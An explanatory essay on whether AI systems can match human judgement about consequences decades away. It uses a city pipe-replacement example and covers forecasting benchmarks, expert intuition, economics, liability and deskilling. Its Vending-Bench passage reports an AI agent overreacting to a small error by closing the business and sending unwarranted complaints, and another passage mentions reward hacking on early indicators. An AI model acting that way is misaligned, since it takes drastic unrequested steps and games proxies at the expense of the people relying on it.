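For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but both require judging quality without a program to check the answer.

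Length alone doesn't make a test resemble a job, either. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the next decision depends on what has already failed. The pipe programme has this structure too, but it also changes during the work. When the council cuts the budget, for example, the engineer has to decide which parts of her plan still make sense, often years before the condition of the pipes can show whether she was wrong.

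## Who can judge consequences that arrive years later

A system can complete a long task well and still make choices that turn out badly years later. Suppose the city in the pipe example asks an AI system for a thirty-year replacement programme. The system ranks the pipes by how often similar ones have burst, reconciles the maps, keeps every year within budget, makes no arithmetic errors and delivers a plan that a reviewer accepts within the week. If hotter summers dry out the clay under the northern districts, pipes there will start to crack in the 2040s, and the city will have spent its money elsewhere. METR's time horizon doesn't capture this kind of failure, because even a short task can have consequences that take decades to appear.

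Long-term judgement can mean foreseeing effects, weighing them against present gains, or bearing them. A city engineer foresees effects when she estimates how likely a water main is to burst by 2049 and what the water would damage. She weighs them when she decides how much the city should give up now to prevent the burst. The people who bear the effects are those who live with them, such as patients in a nearby hospital, and she may not be among them. A person can do one of these without being able to do another. An actuary, for example, may predict floods accurately and have no idea how much a city should spend on preventing them.

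Foreseeing and weighing a decision's consequences are cognitive work, so AI systems must do both at least as well as people to fully replace them. Living with the consequences is not work, and it matters to the quality of the work only if it leads to better decisions. This is true regardless of who should be legally responsible for the decision.

### The argument from lived consequences

One argument holds that it does, and that people therefore have an advantage.

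1. Natural selection favoured people whose choices worked out over a lifetime.
2. People live with the results of their decisions and learn from them.
3. Their institutions preserve the lessons of older decisions.
4. Developers score language models within minutes or days, so models never learn from slow consequences.

If all four premises are true, people should judge distant consequences better than models trained in this way.

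The first premise is wrong about what natural selection rewarded, which was surviving offspring. Someone who emptied a lake of fish and raised eight children left more descendants than a neighbour who spared the fish and raised two. Selection probably favoured some foresight, such as storing food for the winter, and caring for children makes parents think a couple of decades further ahead, but neither requires the ability to estimate how fast iron corrodes in clay.

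People also discount the future, which means that they value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it. Some discounting is sensible, since a promised benefit may never arrive, but people often do it steeply and inconsistently. Psychologists describe the pattern as hyperbolic discounting. A reward *A* that arrives after *t* years has a present value of

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kt*)

where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.5, $130 in a year is worth about $87 today, so a person offered $100 now will take it. Now put both payments off by ten years. The $100 is worth $16.67 today and the $130 is worth $20, so the same person prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the tenth year comes, she will change her mind, although nothing about the offer has changed. Exponential discounting, which takes off the same percentage for every year of delay, never produces such a reversal. A council that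 discounts hyperbolically can sincerely plan to double its spending on pipes in ten years and then postpone the increase when the time comes.

A language model may have picked up the same inconsistency from human text, but the software around it can apply one discount rate every time. Choosing the rate is harder. If a burst main would certainly do $1 million of damage in 2049, preventing it is worth about $647,000 in 2027 at 2% a year, but only $342,000 at 5%, so replacing the main for $500,000 is worthwhile only at the lower rate. Better forecasting can't settle the choice, because people disagree about the rate partly for ethical reasons. The engineer has no special insight into it either, and may well use whatever rate her city's finance department gives her.

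The second premise is often false for decisions whose results take decades to appear. An engineer who decides at 45 not to replace the main will be 67 when it bursts, and probably retired. The councillors who set her budget will have left office long before. Even if she is still working, she learns about only some of her mistakes, because once she replaces a pipe, she can't find out whether it would have lasted another forty years.

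Models can train on building codes, standards and inquiry reports, and AI systems can look them up. This weakens even the best part of the argument, which is that institutions preserve lessons such as those from fires that no living architect remembers. Histories and biographies, which describe what decisions led to over decades, are also available in writing. A model's knowledge of slow consequences is second-hand, but so is most of what people know about them. People still have an advantage where their knowledge is unrecorded, as with the engineer's suspicion about one foundry.

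### When experience can be trusted

Experience makes some professionals confident without making them skilled. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to explain why. They came from opposing traditions: Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the work contains regular patterns that signal what is coming and the expert has had enough practice, with timely feedback, to learn them.

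Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, several of which had not appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Confidence doesn't distinguish the two groups. Kahneman once assessed candidates for Israeli army officer training and was convinced he could tell who would do well, until results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

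The pipe engineer's work partly meets the conditions. Age, material and soil help predict bursts, and in a large network she sees enough bursts to learn which pipes are likely to fail soon. She gets far less practice at thirty-year plans, since she may make only one. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal. Auditors, for example, can be expert at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

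Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between them, he infected them and made his predictions come true. The engineer's feedback is also misleading if she replaces every pipe she mistrusts, because she can't find out whether those pipes would have lasted.

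The two conditions apply to AI models as well as to people. A model could learn from the pipe-burst records of five hundred cities over fifty years, far more feedback than one engineer gets in a career. It would have no advantage where there are no patterns to find. It would also learn the engineers' mistakes if the records omit what would have happened to the pipes they replaced. To get better evidence, a city would have to leave some suspect pipes in the ground on purpose.

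### How far ahead experts can see

The best-known evidence on human foresight comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of political and economic forecasts from specialists in the late twentieth century. The specialists struggled to beat forecasters from other fields and, on matters such as changes of leader or policy, a simple extrapolation of past rates. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They asked readers to imagine how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

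That conclusion goes beyond Tetlock's data. He later wrote that experts' accuracy had declined toward chance five years out, but his original scores, given in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, show only a modest decline from an already low level. On the scale he used, experts' forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years.

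Some of his forecasts looked 25 years ahead, and the last came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and from 1997 about whose borders would change. They used the Brier score,

(*f* − *x*)²

where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores 0.01, one who gave 90% to something that didn't scores 0.81, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

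On nuclear weapons, specialists' forecasts had an average error score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. The specialists also beat a formula that was given the frequency of such events in advance, but not the countries where they would happen. On borders, specialists and non-specialists did about equally well (0.097 and 0.092), and errors grew with time two and a half times as fast as for nuclear weapons. Both groups still beat the formula. So people can sometimes forecast events 25 years ahead, and specialist knowledge helps on some subjects.

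The study was small, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the forecasters answered in a hurry. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Pipe corrosion is slow-moving too, and Tetlock and colleagues compare such forecasts to those of structural engineers, who can't predict the day a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the slope and soil raise the risk. The engineer has a better chance of predicting how her iron pipes will corrode than which tram lines the council will build.

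She can still go wrong in adding up small risks. If a pipe has a probability *f* of bursting each year, independently of other years, its chance of bursting at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 1% annual risk compounds to 26% over thirty years. Tetlock and colleagues point out that some people add the yearly risks, which gives 30% and is too high, while others in effect average them and leave the risk at 1%. People commonly underestimate how quickly risk accumulates. Any computer can do this calculation correctly, which removes one source of human error but leaves the problem of estimating the annual risk.

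### AI forecasters and skilled people

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting events weeks or months ahead. The benchmark *ForecastBench* (2024) uses only questions whose answers are unknown when a system submits its forecasts, so the answers can't be in its training data. Some questions come from data series such as share prices or economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern events with no close precedent. The benchmark compares the systems with a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

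The superforecasters were clearly ahead at first. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems the figure was 14% to 16%, which makes a real gap more plausible.

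The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving machines with a human record that is no longer updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the institute concedes that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

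*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises the separate problem that a system can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the current market price, which entrants are given with each question. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. This doesn't contradict the claim that the two are at parity, but on market questions parity may mean little more than that both are about as good as the market.

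Live tournaments show a similar pattern. Professional forecasters outscored the bots on the forecasting site Metaculus in each of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, although one of those leads could have been due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, so the result doesn't show that Metaculus's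 professionals have lost their lead.

None of these systems has lived through the consequences of anything. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company accepts that models lack the feel for how things usually go that people get from experience. He now thinks this matters less than he once did, because people often rely on that feel when proper research would take too long, and a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, an AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For forecasts a few months ahead, wide reading seems to make up for most of what models lack in experience.

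Skill at forecasting over months may not carry over to thirty years. The forecasting cup covers four months, and ForecastBench produces its main ranking of a system after 50 days. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better over periods of years, but Hindustan Times points out that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Habits learned on short-range questions might even do harm. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the rule that things change more slowly than you think, which serves forecasters well over months but could mislead them badly over decades.

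Choosing also requires a different kind of forecast from the ones these tests score, because the engineer needs to know what difference replacing a pipe would make. Suppose a system correctly predicts that districts with many new pipes will have the most bursts. This may be because engineers replace pipes where the network is worst, but someone who took the prediction as advice would stop replacing them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay based on conversations with the institute's researchers, reports that they had tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, and were preparing a better test.

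### Running a shop and maintaining a program

Simulated businesses test choices as well as predictions. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a vending machine over many simulated days, ordering stock by email and sending instructions to a second program that did the physical work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed well in its best run. In its shortest, which lasted about 18 days, it assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and so couldn't restock the machine. Waiting a few days would have fixed this small mistake, but the model looked for a support team that didn't exist, sent out notices closing the business, and later emailed a complaint about fees charged after the closure.

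That model is now old, but newer agents also have trouble with this kind of work. *AutoVend* (October 2026) tests them on a network of machines that share a warehouse. Stock earns nothing until somebody takes it from the warehouse to a machine, and each visit costs money, so an agent has to predict what customers will want. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that reorders stock by fixed rules. Since that program has no judgement, the result reflects badly on the agents, but it doesn't show how they compare with a human manager.

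These tests cover months of trading at most. They also score agents on profit within the simulation, so an agent's score would not drop if it damaged the firm's reputation for the following year.

In software, researchers can make delayed consequences appear sooner. A program has to be modified for years as its users and the laws they work under change. A programmer who stores every address as a single line of text will pass today's tests, but will make trouble for whoever later has to sort customers by postcode. Researchers can ask a system to build a first version, reveal each new requirement only after it has met the last, and continue through dozens of changes, which might fit a decade of maintenance into a week. If each change takes more work than the last and breaks more of what used to work, the early choices were poor.

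METR found that systems did much worse when people judged their code as a whole. This gives some reason to expect trouble over longer periods, but the evidence is indirect because the reviewers judged the code as it stood, not after years of changes. Even a good result on a sped-up test would apply mainly to software. The system would get a new requirement every few hours and could change course each time, whereas a city that buries the wrong pipe has to dig up the street to fix it.

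### Testing decades without waiting for them

Anyone can now get an AI forecast about the distant future. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) asked a commercial system whether Americans would have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Within five minutes it gave a 7% chance and sensible reasons, such as that more than 200 viruses cause colds. Nobody can score that forecast until 2040, and even then it will show almost nothing about the system's accuracy, because a 7% forecast could have been reasonable even if infections halve.

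Old human forecasts are of little use as a comparison. Open Philanthropy looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Most gave no probabilities, and few came with a simple baseline to show whether the question was hard. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because nobody had planned to check their accuracy.

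Because history happens only once, a ranking of long-range forecasters also depends partly on luck, however long researchers wait. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their 25-year forecasts as if events had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear bomb by 2022 and vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

One substitute for waiting is to test a model on past events it doesn't know about. Forecasting start-ups already do this over short periods. They give a system only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, change the instructions and run it again. In principle, a machine could get thousands of rounds of practice at decisions a person makes only once, since a person can't forget the outcome and try again. But the answer can leak in through the training data or a web search, and *AI forecasting in 2026* questions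 claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on such tests.

Training a model only on old text reduces the danger that its training data includes later events. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model trained on text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is a rough measure of foresight, since a description of a later event may be improbable just because it contains words such as "television". The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports the model's answer to a question about a second world war. The answer was that the madness of 1914–1918 had passed, though it included a warning about lingering hatreds in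 Europe. Many well-informed people in 1930 would have given much the same answer. Some later knowledge had leaked into the model anyway, including facts about Roosevelt's presidency, partly because old books are reprinted with new prefaces.

A fairer version would give such a model and present-day people the same historical decisions, disguised so that the people couldn't recognise them. For example, both could receive a city's pipe records up to 1985 and choose which pipes to replace. The bursts since then would show who chose better, at least among the pipes the city didn't replace. The test could be done in an afternoon and still measure foresight over thirty years. However, the model would need to be far more capable than *talkie*, and there may not be enough old text to train one.

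Real history happens only once, but a simulation can be run many times. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations over centuries. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see the range of outcomes and the effect of that decision. But like the vending simulations, the game contains only the causes that its programmers put in. A system that learns to govern in Freeciv learns the game's rules, which may differ from how real societies work. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims only that the game may show how much harder forecasts about causes are than ordinary ones.

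The remaining substitute is to measure something early that usually goes with the later result. Doctors did this in the 1980s when they gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. An early indicator is especially risky as a reward for AI because training on it can lead to reward hacking.

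Indicators are safer for checking decisions already made. After five years, the city could dig up samples of the pipes that the engineer and the AI system each chose to leave in the ground, and measure how much of the iron had corroded. That would show long before 2049 whose estimates of the pipes' condition were closer, but not whether either of them was right to put the hospital's protection ahead of the quiet lane's.

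## How long human judgement keeps its place

If weighing outcomes is a separate ability from estimating them, people might keep doing the weighing after machines have taken over the estimates.

### Prediction and the worth of outcomes

In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) divide decisions into prediction and judgment. They regard advances in AI as improvements in prediction, and define judgment as working out what each possible outcome would be worth. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which also covers estimating what will happen. In their model, someone chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on how things turn out, and working out the payoffs takes effort.

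Suppose a town has to decide whether to hold an outdoor concert when a storm is possible. Cancelling is worth 0, a dry concert is worth 1, and a storm during the concert does harm *L*. If the probability of a storm is *p*, the town should go ahead when

*L* < (1 − *p*) / *p*

Suppose a town is deciding whether to hold an outdoor concert when there is a chance *p* of a storm. Let *L* be how many times worse a storm would be than a dry concert would be good. If *p* is 10%, the town should go ahead only if *L* is less than nine. A forecaster can supply *p*, but somebody has to settle *L*, which may include a risk to life. If forecasts became perfect, the size of *L* would stop mattering, because the town would cancel whenever a storm was coming.

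Better prediction makes careful judgement less valuable in this example, but in other cases it makes judgement more valuable, because knowing what will happen is of little use without knowing how much it matters. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the same three economists, shows that better prediction affects different types of judgement in opposite ways. Leaving prediction to machines and judgement to people therefore wouldn't give people a secure share of the work, even if prediction and judgement were entirely separate abilities.

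AI systems may become able to predict human judgements about what an outcome is worth. Agrawal and his co-authors say people use judgement when nobody can describe the objective in code. In 2018 that excluded machines from many decisions, but a language model can take an objective in ordinary words or infer one from past decisions. A model that has read forty years of council minutes might predict quite well how much the council would pay to avoid a small risk to life.

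Prediction works only if there is already an answer to predict. When residents disagree about the hospital and the lane, or have never thought about it, more data won't settle the matter, and the city's engineer can't look the answer up either. She or the council settles it by deciding, which they can do because they have an authority the machine lacks, not because they have greater ability.

### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

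Felin and Holweg give people a larger role in *Theory Is All You Need*. They argue that human thought works forward from theories, while AI works backward from data.

1. New knowledge often starts with a belief that the existing data does not support.
2. People can hold such beliefs, reason about causes, and run experiments that produce the missing data.
3. AI systems can believe only what the patterns in past data support.

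"Theory Is All You Need" (Felin and Holweg, 2024) concludes that AI can't produce real novelty and won't replace people in decisions under uncertainty, such as a company's choice of strategy.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that human flight was impossible. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in it. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Felin and Holweg think anyone who matched their beliefs to this evidence would have given up. The Wrights instead asked why each attempt had failed. They watched how birds position their wings in a turn, built a wind tunnel, and found that some of Lilienthal's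 figures for lift were too high.

Felin and Holweg admit that they picked this example "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or delusional. Inventors of perpetual motion machines were as stubborn as the Wrights, so holding beliefs against the evidence is not much of an advantage in itself. The Wrights had an advantage because they tested their beliefs, and they changed their minds about lift when their wind tunnel results contradicted the published numbers.

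People can test an idea without believing in it. An investor who gives a project a 2% chance should still pay for it if success would return a hundred times the cost. Likewise, an AI system could keep its beliefs in line with the evidence and still run the experiment. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by how willing someone is to act on it, so by their measure a system willing to run experiments on flight would believe in it strongly enough.

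They also claim that a language model can't generate new knowledge or solve new problems. The proofs that AI systems have since found for open mathematical problems refute this as a general statement. A defender could reply that a proof needs no new data, but that in most fields someone has to collect it. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) gives a good example. No statistical model of Volkswagen's share price could have foreseen its fall of nearly 30% in 2015, because the company was hiding the cause, software that cheated emissions tests. Askitas expects limits of this kind to preserve a role for human judgement.

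But people who looked only at the share price missed it too. The researchers who exposed the problem had fitted instruments to the cars and driven them on ordinary roads. An AI system could ask for a road test if it thought of the idea, but the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied seem so far to be poor at deciding what to test. That is evidence of a limit of present systems, and Felin and Holweg need much stronger evidence for their claim.

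### Formulas and experts

Felin and Holweg were partly answering Kahneman, who wrote in his *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), "I don't see any reason to set limits on what AI can do." He thought people should hand decisions to algorithms whenever possible. His confidence came more from how badly experts compare with very simple formulas than from what AI could do at the time.

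The psychologist Paul Meehl made that comparison famous in 1954. He reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the results were counted, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close. Tetlock's political experts, who struggled to beat simple extrapolation, fit the same pattern.

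Kahneman described an odder result, according to the notes on his remarks in Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch*. Researchers fitted an equation to clinicians' many predictions about patients, without using the patients' actual outcomes. The equation predicted those outcomes better than the clinicians did. Kahneman attributes this to noise, the random variation that makes someone judge the same case differently on different days.

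A formula that copies an expert's rule can predict better than the expert. Suppose an engineer rates pipes for their risk of bursting, using a consistent rule that accounts for 64% of the variation in her ratings, while tiredness and mood account for the rest. If the rule alone has a correlation of 0.5 with actual bursts, her ratings have a correlation of 0.5 × √0.64, or 0.4. A formula that applies her rule without the effects of tiredness and mood has a correlation of 0.5.

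This assumes that whatever the formula leaves out is random. If it also leaves out her suspicion about pipes from one foundry, it may discard knowledge along with the noise. Meehl illustrated the problem with a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he nearly always does on this day of the week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A formula can't use a fact it has no variable for. A language model can read that the professor broke his leg, so it may avoid some of the mistakes that formulas needed a human to catch.

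Language models are noisy too, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random and rewording a question can change the answer. MIT Sloan reports Kahneman as saying that the great advantage of algorithms is that they have no noise, which is true of an equation but not of a language model. Someone can still run the model twenty times and average the results, which is harder to do with an engineer.

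Meehl's finding is strong evidence against the idea that experienced people have a special gift for estimating outcomes, but it has little bearing on what those outcomes are worth. In those studies, people had already chosen parole violation as the outcome to predict, and the formulas did not have to weigh the harm of keeping a harmless man in prison against the harm of releasing a dangerous one.

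### Work for people who are worse at everything

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that people could still have paid work even if AI systems eventually match or surpass them at all cognitive work. His reasons are comparative advantage, customers who may prefer a human, and tasks that may seem wrong to leave to a machine.

Comparative advantage is the economist's explanation of why two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The same reasoning applies to an office that has one AI system and one employee:

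| | Contracts reviewed in an hour | Interviews held in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 40 | 10 |
| Employee | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better than the employee at both interviewing people and reviewing contracts. But it could review four contracts in the six minutes it takes to hold an interview, while the employee gives up only one contract for each interview. If machine time is scarce, the office gets the most done when the employee holds the interviews and the machine reviews the contracts.

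The employee still has a task, but she may not be able to live on what it pays. If the AI system costs $5 an hour to run, it can conduct an interview for 50 cents. She needs an hour to do the same, so no employer who cares only about the result will pay her more than 50 cents an hour. She could earn a living wage only if machine time became much more expensive. At $200 an hour, for example, her interview would be worth $20. Her income would therefore depend on whether demand for AI grew faster than people could build chips and power stations.

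The example also leaves out everything an employer pays besides wages. The employee needs a desk, and somebody has to correct her mistakes. If she slows down a process that otherwise runs in seconds, her work may be worth less than nothing. A minimum wage would stop an employer from paying her only 50 cents, but she would probably lose her job as a result.

Susskind accepts that the principle doesn't guarantee well-paid work. In his models, wages can fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have a more hopeful model, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that the economy keeps creating new tasks in which people have the advantage.

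### Wanting a person to do it

Customers sometimes pay for how something is done as well as for the result. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, and people still follow human chess with enthusiasm because they want to watch someone struggle. A dying patient may want company from someone who knows what fear is, and a machine can't provide that by being more competent.

Susskind warns against seeing this preference everywhere. Many clients put up with personal contact only to get a tax return filed, though professionals often say that clients value it. Many of these clients left once software could file the return. Preferring a human can also be expensive. If a human counsellor charges $100 an hour and an equally helpful AI system charges $1, a client who chooses the human has to value the counsellor's humanity at $99 an hour or more. Some clients will, and rich clients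 are more likely to.

Customers never see most cognitive work being done. People who turn on a tap don't wonder whether a person or a program ranked the pipes for repair, and the same goes for insurance pricing, stock control and most legal drafting. A preference for humans could keep many teachers, therapists and musicians in work, but it gives little protection to people whose customers never meet them. Tastes may change too, and people who grow up with AI tutors may find human ones slow and judgemental.

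### Who answers for the burst main

If the main bursts in 2049 and floods the hospital, who has to pay will depend on local law. In England and Wales, the Water Industry Act 1991 makes the water company liable for most damage from its burst mains, whether or not anyone was at fault. The hospital would get its money even if no human had looked at the plan for twenty years. In many other places, the hospital would have to prove negligence, so its lawyers would ask who made the decision and whether a competent engineer would have made the same one.

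Other rules require a person at an earlier stage. American states generally require a licensed engineer to seal the plans for public works. She can lose her licence for negligent work, whereas an AI system has no licence or money to lose. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including safety components in the water supply. A program that plans replacements decades ahead might not count as high-risk.

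Laws that require a person to sign off on work keep someone responsible without keeping many people employed. One engineer could sign the plans that an AI system drafts for fifty cities. She is still doing part of the work if she has time to read them properly and sometimes sends one back. If she signs without being able to follow the reasoning, her signature mainly establishes who is liable. AI has then replaced her cognitive work, and she keeps her job only because the law requires her signature.

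People want a human to decide for different reasons, and some of those reasons will last longer than others. Those who want human judges because humans judge better lose that reason once machines judge better. Others may think that defendants are entitled to be judged by a fellow human being, or that residents are entitled to be governed by people they can vote out. These reasons don't depend on how well machines perform, but insisting on them could still become harder to justify. If human judges convicted one in a hundred innocent defendants and a machine convicted one in ten thousand, those who kept the human judges would have to justify themselves to the 99 additional people wrongly convicted for every ten thousand innocent defendants.

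People may hand over decisions long before machines can match human judgement. In a model by Agrawal and colleagues, people delegate some decisions even when human input would have improved them. Making a decision takes attention, so people may prefer a good-enough decision made for them to a better one that would take them an afternoon.

### Skills that people stop using

Delegation may also wear down the judgement that people would need to take a decision back. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at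 least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

The study was observational, so it cannot establish that delegation caused the fall, though a drop of six percentage points in three months among experienced doctors would be alarming if it did. In examinations that used the AI after its introduction, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original rate. Either the doctors got worse so fast that even AI assistance didn't make up for it, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload.

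Randomised trials give cleaner evidence, but mostly about learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with access to an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the group that had the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant had saved them only about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Within that group, developers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

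*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse than those students on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did no detectable harm to exam scores. The damage therefore isn't inevitable, but the hint version makes users do the thinking, and a busy employee may not choose it.

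None of these studies followed anyone for years or measured judgement about conflicting aims. Still, the mechanism is the one Kahneman and Klein described, in which expertise comes from practice with timely feedback. An engineer who spends ten years approving a machine's rankings gets little practice at ranking. She may be least able to catch its mistakes when they are rare and strange, which is when the city most needs her to. Full replacement requires AI systems to do the work at least as well as people, and they could meet that standard partly because people have got worse.

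### Young workers and the first rung

People usually gain experience by doing simple work under supervision, and AI may be taking that work first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is so about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others.

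The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI may replace knowledge that is written down, which is most of what new graduates have, while making what people learn on the job more valuable.

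They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already moving apart at times before ChatGPT. The measure also counts some people twice. A graduate who becomes a care worker because no software firm will hire her lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other.

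Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, searched a national household survey for signs that AI was hurting recent graduates' employment and found none. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education, and compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because graduate unemployment jumps every June. The unemployment rate was 7.3%, within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

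Both results can be right, because the Stanford study counts jobs in certain occupations, while the unemployment rate counts people who want work and have none. The graduate who became a care worker counts as a loss in the Stanford study but isn't unemployed. A household survey also reaches few people in such a narrow group, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment. Fairlie and Wu themselves warn that people who graduate in 2027 or later may fare worse if firms keep increasing their use of AI.

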